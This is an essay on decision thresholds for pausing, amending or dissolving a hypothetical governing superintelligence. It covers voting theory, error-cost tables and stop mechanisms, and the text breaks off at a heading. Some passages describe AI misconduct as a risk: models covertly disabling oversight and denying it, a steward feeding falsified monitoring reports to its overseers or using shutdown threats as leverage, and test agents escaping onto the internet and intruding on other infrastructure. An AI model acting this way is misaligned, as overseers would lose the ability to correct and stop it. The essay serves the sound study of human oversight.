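# Few to pause, many to dissolve: decision thresholds for halting a governing superintelligence

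## What a two-level scheme for stopping a governing AI consists of

A two-level stopping rule lets a small group halt an authority for a short time, but requires a much larger group to agree before anyone ends that authority or rewrites its mandate. Some constitutions, factories and software projects use rules of this kind. It is an open question whether one would suit a *steward*, meaning a superintelligent AI that people have entrusted with governing. Nobody has built such a system, whose abilities would far exceed those of any person or institution across most fields.

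The nearest published description is in Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which outlines what Rost calls a bounded superintelligent authority. Its constitution confines it to named tasks, such as resolving coordination failures, watching for existential risks or checking that parties keep to a treaty. Lower tiers of government keep every other power. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must reauthorise it at intervals. Rost does not propose building one or claim that it would work.

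Rost regards results as the strongest case for government by AI. Some problems exceed what existing governments can manage, and if institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes, a demonstrably better decision-maker has a claim to decide. He adds that the argument still depends on someone who can judge the outcomes by an independent standard and notice when they go wrong, so supporters of an AI steward need a means of correction as much as sceptics do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) complained that people who wrote moral principles for AI never included an "emergency exit" in case the principles were mistaken. Republican political philosophy gives a reason to have a means of correction even if the steward never errs. On Philip Pettit's definition, which Rost applies to the case, people are unfree when someone has an uncontrolled capacity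 to interfere with them, even if that capacity is never used.

The two-level scheme assumes that the steward stops when told to, since voting thresholds do nothing against one that resists. Rost calls corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical one, because a corrigible superintelligence accepts constraints it could overcome. It might do so because it values being correctable, because its architecture prevents it from getting around them, or because it concludes by its own reasoning that human trust is worth keeping. Rost treats none of these as settled. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) states that the kill switch "is a comfort only while machines remain fallible". Even if the steward obeys valid orders, the people who give them may depend on it for the information they use to decide.

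### Pause, amendment and dissolution

A *pause* temporarily halts some or all of the steward's governing activity and is meant to be reversible. *Dissolution* ends the steward's mandate for good. *Amendment* makes a lasting change to the steward's goals, powers or rules but leaves it in office. Giving the steward a new goal can do more harm than removing it, because it still holds power.

Whether a halt can be reversed depends on the state in which it leaves the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), provides for a "stop" button or similar procedure with which human overseers can bring a high-risk AI system "to a halt in a safe state". A *safe state* is one in which halting the system does no harm. This may be simple to arrange for a factory machine, but someone has to design a safe state for a steward that allocates electricity or medicine.

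A pause in this sense also differs from the "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their term covers the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. A pause stops one system that already governs and that people may have come to rely on.

Suppose a panel of twelve uses the same voting threshold for pause, amendment and dissolution. If the threshold is three votes, the panel can act within the hour, but three members who are mistaken or bribed can permanently end the government over the objections of the other nine. If it is nine, four members who are asleep, frightened or under the steward's influence can delay a halt while the damage continues. A threshold of seven still lets six members obstruct an urgent halt, and seven votes to five is thin support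 for an irreversible change of government.

A single threshold for both pausing and dissolution fails because the errors it has to guard against differ greatly in severity. A *false pause*, one that nothing warranted, does little harm if it ends soon and the steward has a safe state to halt in. A *missed emergency*, in which nobody triggers a pause in time, may do great harm. A mistaken dissolution, unlike a pause, does not end after 14 days. This is why the threshold is low for pausing and high for dissolution, but the reasoning depends heavily on the pause being reversible. If 14 days without the steward would wreck the hospitals, or if one pause can follow another without limit, the three people who can trigger a pause effectively have the power of dissolution.

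### The example scheme

The following numbers are an illustration. Nobody has proposed them, and their only use is to make the trade-offs countable.

In the example scheme, twelve people or bodies serve as *pause-holders*, and any three of them (the *trigger threshold*) can pause the steward for 14 days. An *assembly* of 300, whose selection method is left open, can then extend the pause up to three times, by 60 days each time. The first extension requires more than half of the assembly, the second 60% and the third 70%. A rule that requires a larger majority for each renewal is called an *escalator* and has precedents in emergency law. Dissolution requires 75% of the assembly in two votes 180 days apart. This *upper threshold* of 75% also applies to amendment. The *default* is what happens when time runs out without enough votes to decide otherwise. In this scheme, the pause lapses and the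 steward resumes.

The last column of the table gives the *blocking minority*, the smallest group that can prevent a decision. The figures are based on all 300 members of the assembly, present or absent.

| Decision | Votes needed | Effect | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a pause | 3 of 12 | Halt until day 14 | 10 |
| First extension | 151 of 300 | Halt until day 74 | 150 |
| Second extension | 180 of 300 | Halt until day 134 | 121 |
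| Third extension | 210 of 300 | Halt until day 194 | 91 |
| Dissolution or amendment | 225 of 300, twice | Lasting | 76 |

A pause can thus last 194 days at most. Because the two dissolution votes are 180 days apart, the assembly must hold the first within 14 days of the trigger if the steward is to stay halted until the second. If the first vote is on day 30, the second falls on day 210, when the steward will have been back at work for 16 days with its dissolution still pending. Keeping the pause in place for the full 194 days also takes 210 votes, only 15 fewer than ending the mandate.

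### Where the idea comes from

The idea that humans might keep a veto over a superintelligence, but no power to direct it, goes back at least to Yudkowsky's essay. He proposed that the AI's goal should be to act on humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, insofar as those wishes agree. Because the extrapolation might go wrong, he considered appointing a Last Judge, one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

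Yudkowsky was unsure whether a judge would be necessary and thought one would be hard to set up safely. He also saw an argument against any such veto: a judge from the present might reject a good future for bad reasons. An American of 1800, shown the America of 2000, might similarly have recoiled from interracial marriage.

The Last Judge has less power than the name suggests, because the judge acts only once, before launch. In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, the programmers appoint the judge, whereas a later critique, *The proposal to add a Last Judge to an AI*, describes ideas of this kind as giving an off switch to an "Extrapolated Person". The AI may not start until the judge approves, and Yudkowsky expected a moment after which it would be "irrevocably in motion", with no special role left for its makers. The Last Judge therefore offers no model for stopping a governing AI in its tenth year.

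Yudkowsky's rule for the time before that moment is more useful for a two-level scheme: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Programmers may refuse to go on, by a vote of the team or by leaving the choice to the judge, but they may not adjust a running system towards the result they prefer. He noticed that someone who rejects design after design until one suits them has in effect chosen the outcome. He was willing to allow about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), but thought that one should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. Pause-holders who repeatedly halt a steward until it changes course would be steering in the same way.

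He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. Then, in the same essay, he partly withdrew the rule because he feared it would create too much inertia and demand "unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could improve on the programmers' first design. Both remarks concern wishes that an AI would compute and weigh, so they apply only loosely to votes by living people. His worry about inertia is still a fair warning about an upper threshold of 75%, which protects a badly drafted mandate as much as a good one.

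Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) comes much closer to a working procedure. She supposes that the US government has brought the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive field) into a single project under its control. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run immediately. The order would go through a single point of contact, a post that might rotate among senior staff. Whoever held the post would stay away from the model during that time, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need more senior approval. For instance, staff might have to give the compliance and risk-monitoring teams a written justification within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the project's board and a senior executive branch official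 within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to extend the halt or resume training. The President could also order a halt alone.

Giving everyone this authority invites abuse, and Hastings-Woodhouse discusses how an insider could use safety as a pretext to stop work. One alternative is to let staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. She considers immediate authority for everyone more risk-averse, because nobody can rule out a loss of control within hours or even minutes. To limit sabotage, she relies on senior approval for any halt longer than an hour.

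For the board, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends simple majorities on reversible, lower-risk matters and supermajorities on consequential ones that may be irreversible. Changing reporting requirements would take a simple majority, while deploying a newly trained model inside the project or resuming training after a pause would take a supermajority. Under her rule, a pause therefore continues unless a supermajority votes to end it, whereas in the example scheme the steward resumes work unless a supermajority of the assembly votes to stop it. The Last Judge, like her board, defaults to inaction, since nothing starts without approval.

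The reversal arises because both authors write about developing an AI, not living under one. Yudkowsky writes that before launch one can always say no and humanity "will be no worse off than before". Halting a training run loses time and perhaps a lead over a rival, but halting a governing AI leaves courts, payments or power supplies without the system that was running them. A rule that keeps it halted until a supermajority agrees to restart it would also let a minority abolish it. Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure therefore gives good support to the lower level of the scheme, which has an easy trigger and requires more approval for longer halts, but much less to the upper level. A critic could even use the procedure against the example scheme, arguing that after a serious alarm the burden of proof should fall on those who want the steward back.

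Two search queries in October 2026 found no published proposal that sets both thresholds for a governing superintelligence, though a longer search might find some. Related work covers parts of such a scheme. Rost requires powers to suspend and to dissolve but doesn't specify how many votes either needs. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, expects the project's board to hold ultimate authority over the AI's constitution by default. It favours an explicitly interim arrangement with fixed and weighted votes, which the member countries would renegotiate after some years, but doesn't specify the majority needed for a pause or a dissolution. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay that calls for a draft constitution for superintelligence, is mainly about the values such a document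 should contain.

### What any scheme has to settle

Whatever its numbers, a scheme for stopping a steward needs answers to six questions.

- Who can trigger a pause: one person, as among Hastings-Woodhouse's staff, or several together, and on what evidence?
- What stops? A halt of "some or all" governing activity could mean a freeze on new decisions or a complete shutdown, and the example scheme does not yet distinguish them.
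- How long does the halt last before someone has to decide again, and how soon may the same people call another?
- Who can extend it, and does each extension need more votes than the last?
- Who can amend or dissolve the mandate, by what majority, and after what delay?
- What happens by default, when a deadline passes and nobody has the votes?

The last answer, the default, can undo the others. If the steward restarts by default, the absence of 91 assembly members can put a dangerous steward back in operation on day 134. A default of staying halted lets three pause-holders end a government without any vote for dissolution if the assembly does nothing.

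## Why a pause and a dissolution call for different numbers

Jean-Jacques Rousseau proposed two rules for setting majorities in *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). The graver the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. The more urgent the question, the smaller the winning margin can be, and where people have to decide at once, a majority of one vote should be enough. On these rules a dissolution, which is grave and can usually wait, takes many more votes than a pause. But Rousseau's minimum is a majority. In the example scheme, three pause-holders can halt the steward while the other nine want it to carry on, so the low trigger needs a further argument.

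### The cost of being overruled and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock provided much of that argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they consider someone who chooses a group's voting rules without knowing which side of later votes they will be on. This person faces two kinds of cost under every rule.

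External costs are the losses a group's members expect from decisions that other people make. They are highest when any single member can commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock's example is a town where any resident can order road repairs out of general taxes. Each resident gets a mended street but pays only a small share of the bill, so the town spends too much on roads. External costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity, because nobody consents to a decision that harms them.

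Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of people required, slowly at first, because a member who asks too much can be replaced by someone else. Near unanimity they rise steeply, because every member can hold out for concessions. Buchanan and Tullock also count failures to reach agreement among these costs. For a steward, these would include failing to agree on a pause in time.

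The best rule minimizes the sum of external costs and decision-making costs. If x is the share of members who must agree, and the two costs are, for example, a(1 − x)² and bx², the best share is x = a/(a + b). When a and b are equal, that share is one half. If urgency makes b three times as large as a, it is a quarter, or 3 of 12. If irreversibility makes a three times as large as b, it is three quarters, or 9 of 12. These results match the example scheme but are no evidence for it, since the ratios can be chosen to fit. Buchanan and Tullock gave no formula for their curves, and with other shapes the best rule can be to let anyone decide alone or to require everybody to agree.

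Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should use different rules for different kinds of decision. A person may rationally insist on near-unanimity when a collective decision could take their property, but would accept a less demanding rule for most ordinary government business. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they add that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always want unanimous consent. An assembly with months to discuss a dissolution can require more agreement than a panel with an hour to stop the damage.

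The model only partly applies to a steward. It assumes that people are unsure which side they will be on, and Buchanan and Tullock warned that their analysis has little relevance for a society with permanent coalitions, one of which holds a clear advantage. A steward could create such coalitions by consistently favouring certain regions or industries. The people who gained would know before any vote that they opposed dissolution, and they might support a 75% threshold for that reason alone.

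### The case for a simple majority

Two political theorists gave a precise argument for simple majority rule a few years after Buchanan and Tullock, who had seen nothing special about 51%. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considered a committee of n members in which adopting a proposal takes k votes, where k can be any number from 1 to n. The committee can disappoint a member by rejecting something they support or by imposing something they oppose. Rae treated the two disappointments as equally bad and assumed that each member was as likely to vote yes as no. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that a simple majority is then the only rule that minimises the chance of disappointment, provided that members vote independently and do not know their future preferences. In a committee of five, by Rae's count, a member gets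 their way 11 times in 16 under a simple majority, but only 17 times in 32 if adopting a proposal takes just one vote or all five.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the same rule, majority voting, makes the fewest errors on questions of fact when both answers are equally likely beforehand and every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right.

Setting separate thresholds for pause and dissolution therefore requires rejecting one of these assumptions, most obviously the equal weights. Rae noted that a conservative would probably mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability. That weighting suits a dissolution. A pause calls for the opposite weighting, since a missed emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary pause. Emergencies should also be much rarer than false alarms, so the two answers are not equally likely to be right beforehand.

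Rae also gave a working example of a threshold below one half. Any four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can require the court to hear a case. Such rules risk contradictory decisions, since two separate minorities can each win, but hearing one case does not stop the court from hearing another or settle who should win. The precedent suits a pause better than a dissolution, and it supports letting a minority start a pause but not end one. If three pause-holders could halt the steward and three others could restart it, each group would undo the other's decision.

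### Counting errors on a panel of twelve

Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied a similar trade-off in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. When a committee of fixed size requires more members to agree before approving a project, it approves fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. On a pause panel, a higher trigger threshold means fewer false pauses and more missed emergencies.

Suppose that each of the twelve pause-holders independently signs with probability 0.7 when an incident is a real emergency and 0.05 when it is not. The chance that exactly j of them sign is

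C(12, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ʲ

where p is 0.7 or 0.05 and C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from twelve. If a pause takes k signatures, the panel misses an emergency when fewer than k people sign. It starts a false pause when k or more sign without cause.

Suppose also that 1 incident in 100 is real and that a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false pause. If the harm of one false pause counts as 1, the expected harm per incident is 0.01 × 10,000 × the chance of a miss, plus 0.99 × the chance of a false pause. All these inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured how people would behave when watching a steward.

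| Signatures needed (k) | Missed emergency | False pause | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005% | 46% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.0015% | 12% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.17% | 0.22% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.95% | 0.02% | 0.95 |
| 7 | 12% | below 0.0001% | 12 |
| 9 | 51% | below 0.0001% | 51 |

The expected loss is lowest at three signatures. Requiring a fourth would change the outcome only when exactly three people sign, which happens in 0.15% of real emergencies and 1.7% of other incidents. It would reduce the loss from false pauses by about 0.02 but increase the loss from missed emergencies by about 0.15. Requiring only two would make missed emergencies even rarer but false pauses more common. If an incident came up every week, there would be about six false pauses a year instead of about one. At 14 days each, six false pauses would keep the steward halted for nearly a quarter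 of the year.

The result does not depend heavily on the figure of 10,000. Three signatures remain best as long as a miss is between about 1,200 and 51,000 times as bad as a false pause. Even if the two errors were equally bad, the best number would be five, which is still less than half the panel, because a signature from someone who rarely signs without cause is strong evidence. The best number also depends on how common emergencies are. It is two if 1 incident in 10 is real, and four if 1 in 1,000 is. *Are qualified majority rules special?* derives the best majority for the general problem from the initial bias towards the status quo, the voters' ability and the size of the group.

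### The same panel deciding on dissolution

In a vote on dissolution, the same twelve people have the same chances of signing rightly or wrongly, but acting by mistake is now the more harmful error. A mistaken dissolution does 10,000 times as much harm as a failure to pass a justified one, because the panel can try again after a failed vote. If 1 motion in 100 is justified, the expected harm per motion is 0.006 with seven signatures, 0.003 with eight and 0.005 with nine, where 1 is the harm from one failed justified vote. The best threshold is therefore eight signatures, or two-thirds of the panel, compared with three for a pause. Using three for dissolution would raise the expected harm to 194.

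Dissolution requires more signatures than a pause because of the risk of false positives. Three or more people sign an unjustified motion about 2% of the time, which is tolerable for a 14-day halt but reckless for the permanent end of a government. Eight or more sign in less than two of every 100 million unjustified motions. List notes in *What is special about the proportion?* that a special majority also lowers the probability of a false positive in Condorcet's model. However, requiring eight signatures blocks 28% of justified dissolutions at the first attempt. That is bearable if the steward stays halted until the next vote, but much less so if it goes back to work. If half of the motions were justified, perhaps because the panel only voted after an inquiry, the best number would drop to seven.

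The calculation supports a higher threshold for dissolution than for pausing, but not the example scheme's 75% in an assembly of 300. If all 300 members voted independently with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.05, a simple majority would reach the wrong answer less than once in a billion votes. A 75% threshold, or 225 votes, would defeat about 97% of justified dissolutions, because on average only 210 members would vote in favour. In a large body with independent votes, the threshold only has to lie comfortably between the share of members who support a justified motion and the share who support an unjustified one. The case for 75% therefore has to rest on errors that members share, conflicts of interest, or the value of being able to wait.

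### What being able to wait is worth

Moldovanu and Rosar (2019), in *Brexit*, put a figure on that last consideration. A large electorate votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union, and once it has left it cannot return. In each period some people would gain from leaving and others would lose, and the share of winners changes over time. A planner who cares about the average person would leave whenever more than half would gain, if leaving were reversible. When it is not, the required share of winners becomes

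p* = ½ + Δ*

where Δ* is the value of keeping the option to decide later. It grows with the weight that people give to the future.

Suppose, for example, that the share of winners in each period is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If people weight the next period 80% as much as the present one, leaving is worthwhile only when at least 69% would gain. At a weight of 90%, the threshold rises to 76%. If winners are usually in the minority and people give the future enough weight, no majority is large enough to justify leaving.

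Moldovanu and Rosar also found that a threshold that is too low can do much more damage than one that is too high. Voters who expect the others to choose leaving soon anyway see little point in waiting, so they vote for whatever suits them now. The electorate may then leave quickly even when it would be better off never leaving. The harm from too high a threshold is partly offset because, when conditions favour leaving, some people who would lose at first vote for it to avoid a long delay.

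Dissolving a steward corresponds to leaving, and keeping it to remaining, but the comparison works only if the steward is as easy to remove next year as it is today. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants to keep options open, but for her that means being ready to abandon the race to AGI, since losing control of an AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible. If the steward became harder to remove each year, keeping it would be the choice that nobody could undo, and the value of keeping options open would favour dissolution. The argument for a high upper threshold therefore depends on a pause that reliably stops the steward from strengthening its position while the assembly decides.

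A pause also has to be easy to end. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, found that the best majority for an irreversible project in their model is between about 64% and two-thirds, and that a supermajority remains best even when voters can cancel the project later. Cancelling a project in the model takes as large a majority as starting it, and a large electorate hardly ever reaches a second supermajority, so its decisions are rarely reversed. Being technically able to restart the steward would therefore do little to justify a low threshold for pausing it if restarting took a supermajority. The example scheme avoids this problem because its pause lapses by default.

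### Where the calculation is fragile

If halting the steward does lasting harm, a false pause does more harm than the table assumes, and the best number of signatures rises, though slowly. The harm would have to be nearly nine times greater before four signatures became better than three, and almost 400 times greater before five became better than four. Some halts could plausibly be that harmful, but designing a less harmful halt would then be better than moving from three signatures to five.

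The probability of 0.7 is less secure. Using it for every rule assumes that the rule doesn't affect how pause-holders respond, but people who share a decision may also think about blame. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* explains that members of a larger group each have less influence on the outcome, which can magnify individual biases when they have a personal stake in how they vote. A pause-holder who expects to lose their post over a false alarm may leave it to the other eleven to sign. If the probability of signing in a real emergency falls from 0.7 to 0.5, a three-signature rule misses 1.9% of emergencies, over ninety times as many as before, and a two-signature rule becomes better. At 0.3, the three-signature rule misses 25%. Protecting people who sign in good faith could therefore matter more than the choice between two signatures and four.

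The assumption that pause-holders sign independently fails most seriously. Suppose that in 30% of real emergencies a shared source, such as a falsified monitoring report, convinces all twelve pause-holders that nothing is wrong, so they sign only as often as they would on a quiet day. If a pause requires three signatures, the panel then misses 29% of emergencies instead of 0.02%, and the expected loss rises from 0.04 to 29. The panel misses 30% if it needs four signatures and 38% if it needs seven. Requiring one signature would lower the miss rate to 16%, but only because somebody happens to sign for an unrelated reason in almost half of the emergencies where the pause-holders are misled. If misled pause-holders never signed, the panel would miss at least 30% of emergencies at any threshold.

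Making the body larger does not solve the problem either. In a model from *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), all voters share an accuracy that varies from one occasion to the next. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that this shared accuracy is at least one half. That is higher than a single voter's chance of being right, but it stays below 100% however many people vote. For example, if accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3, it averages 0.7 and the correlation between any two votes is only 1/11, yet the majority is never right more than 91% of the time. If the voters were independent and had the same average accuracy, the majority's chance of being right would approach 100% as the group grew.

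The steward itself could be the shared source of error if the pause-holders and the assembly depend on it for information. It could mislead them by mistake or on purpose.

Shared error can also produce a mistaken dissolution. If forged evidence makes 1% of unjustified motions look justified to the whole panel, a threshold of eight signatures lets 0.7% of unjustified motions pass, hundreds of thousands of times the earlier figure. With the same costs as before, the best threshold then becomes all twelve signatures, but that would also block nearly 99% of justified dissolutions. A delay is a better safeguard, because somebody might discover the forgery in the 180 days between the example scheme's two votes, provided they can check the evidence without going through the steward.

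## Who can trigger a pause, and on what evidence

The calculations so far began with twelve people deciding whether to sign, but a real pause begins earlier, when somebody notices that something is wrong. That person needs a way to raise the alarm, enough pause-holders have to sign, whoever carries out the order has to know it is genuine, and the steward has to stop. If any of these steps fails, the steward keeps running, however low the threshold.

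*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), by a law professor, compares the law on stopping escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI. It asks four questions about any power to stop a machine: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. An escalator has a red button that anyone may press, and the danger is visible and takes no expertise to spot. A chemical plant can explode if someone cuts the power abruptly, so the law leaves shutdown to trained operators, who work to limits that engineers set in advance. On a railway, passengers may raise an alarm, but drivers and controllers decide how to respond. With AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each halt a part, but nobody has the authority to halt the whole.

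Legislation has done little to fill that gap. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those cover a system already in operation. The EU AI Act's rule on stop buttons does not specify who may order their use. Under Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to protect life, but the recipient of the order may refuse for good cause. Perez doubts that such a dispersed power could work in a real emergency.

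### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Rules fixed in advance settled most of their disagreements, and Perez decided the hard cases. Removing incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

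Companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers accounted for 209 of the 241 stops, and technical cutoffs inside the system for the other 32. Among the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had an available stop that nobody used. In the other 632, no stop existed, though one could have. Perez coded the missing element as legal authority in 506 of these and technology in 126.

Only a small part of this record involves systems that resemble a steward. Among systems that acted with substantial autonomy, such as driverless cars and robots, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Settling who has the authority to stop a steward would therefore address the most common gap in today's incidents, but perhaps not the one that matters most for a steward. Only two incidents in the whole set involved resistance to being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a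 police officer, and in the other, a chatbot kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

The 80% is not a failure rate for stop mechanisms, because the database collects things that went wrong and seldom includes dangers that someone quietly averted. Perez also did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. The division between law and technology depends heavily on treating deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, 5 needed correction.

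### Seeing the danger and doing nothing

The 340 unused stops matter for a panel with a low threshold because making a pause easier to trigger helps only if people trigger it. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two briefly pulled at him, but nobody used the marked button nearby to stop the escalator. A transit employee stopped it at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

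Every rider had the authority to stop that escalator, and stopping it was safe. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence that the campaign worked, and bystanders usually step in anyway. Perez cites a study of public conflicts in which at least one person intervened in nine cases out of ten. Still, reminders and practice take little effort. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends drills for reporting AI dangers, modelled on CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

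Trained people miss emergencies too. According to Perez, pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, though the rules require them to. In 2014, alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, but the operators blamed a familiar fault in the pipework. The release of toxic gas killed four workers. Pause-holders who have seen a dozen harmless anomalies could easily assume the next one is harmless too.

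### One person, several people or a tripwire

The case for letting anyone trigger a halt is that the people nearest a danger usually see it first. At Toyota's factories, anyone on the production line can pull the *andon* cable to stop the line while staff deal with a suspected fault. In construction and manufacturing, "stop-work authority" programmes protect employees who raise safety concerns or refuse hazardous work. Hastings-Woodhouse wants similar rights for the staff of an AGI project because she expects organisational incentives to favour whoever gives the least worried assessment. She also notes that the US Supreme Court precedent, *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), protects workers who refuse to do a dangerous job themselves but gives them no right to shut the plant.

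The people nearest the danger may be outside the organisation that runs the system. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet, and some 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Under a steward, staff at a hospital that stops receiving medicines might likewise know something was wrong before any pause-holder did.

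It is harder to say how well one-person triggers work. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the practice effective but does not say how often workers pull the cable or how many stops prove justified. The British rail operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised for fear of pranks, but it ordered prominent signs after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

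An insider who wants the steward gone is a more serious threat than a prankster. Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguard is to require senior approval for any halt longer than an hour. This works well for a training run, which an hour's halt delays by about an hour. It is weaker for a steward, because a lone saboteur could halt it during the worst hour of the year, such as the peak of a flood, and again the next day. Requiring three signatures forces the saboteur to find two accomplices.

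Letting many people raise the alarm but fewer order a halt would keep most of the benefit. After a refinery fire in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one. On modern trains, the effect of a passenger alarm also depends on where the train is. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get off safely. Similarly, one person might be able to halt any of the steward's functions that has a reliable safe state, while halting the others would take three signatures.

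People who raise an alarm also need an answer. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. If the pause-holders had to reply by a deadline, a citizen or engineer who warned them about the steward would know whether anyone had read the warning.

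An automatic tripwire works even if no one has the nerve to order a pause. In a chemical plant, sensors trigger a shutdown when a measured condition crosses a limit, and in a common design, so does a loss of power. But a tripwire responds only to what its designers thought to measure, and an attacker can disable it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A steward might also learn to stay just inside every limit, or cause harm through many small decisions that are each acceptable. One study that Perez cites found that a simple monitor caught about 95% of an AI agent's violations, on average between three and four steps in advance, though an agent trying to deceive the monitor would be harder to catch.

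The steward might pause itself. Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), as Perez summarises it, proposes an AI whose main goal is to be switched off. While it is too weak to achieve that, it does useful work as a secondary goal. Once it can defeat its containment, it shuts itself down. The proposal assumes that the developers will then stop building stronger AI.

The valve is a poor trigger for pausing a steward because it responds to capability rather than harm. A steward that governed disastrously but couldn't escape its containment would keep running, while one that could escape would switch itself off even if it governed well. An AI that wants to be off also has a reason to misbehave until people switch it off. A more modest version, in which the steward halts a function and calls for help when it detects its own mistake, would be a useful extra trigger. It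 couldn't replace the human triggers, because a fault that distorts the steward's judgement may also prevent it from noticing the fault. A steward free to stop work whenever it chose could also threaten to stop as a way of gaining leverage.

### How sure the pause-holders have to be

US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 within days of its second fatal crash, on preliminary evidence and before any finding of cause. They were still the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling, but a federal court blocked it because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second ban to the same effect.

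A steward is more like the aircraft, which shared a design, than the rigs, which did not, because a fault in how it handles water supplies may affect every other field in which the same system makes decisions. That is one reason to act on early evidence. Another is that a pause is partly meant to find out what went wrong. A specific written suspicion should be enough to justify a 14-day pause. London's railway byelaws set a comparable standard by forbidding anyone to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Arbitrum, a blockchain network discussed in the next part of this section, requires a full explanation only after the emergency has passed.

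When the reason for a halt is stated, people also know what would end it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. The dispute over the evidence remained unresolved, but Anthropic knew which weakness to fix. It trained a filter to block the method, and worldwide access to the public model resumed on 1 July.

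Pause-holders have particular reason to be careful about evidence from the steward. In experiments that Perez reviews, AI models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it. Perez wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a stop depends. A panel could also include people who learn about the steward in different ways, such as engineers who inspect the system, auditors who check its accounts and local officials who see its effects. Pause-holders can safely count the steward's own warnings towards a pause, but they should give much less weight to its assurances that nothing is wrong.

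### Arbitrum's Security Council

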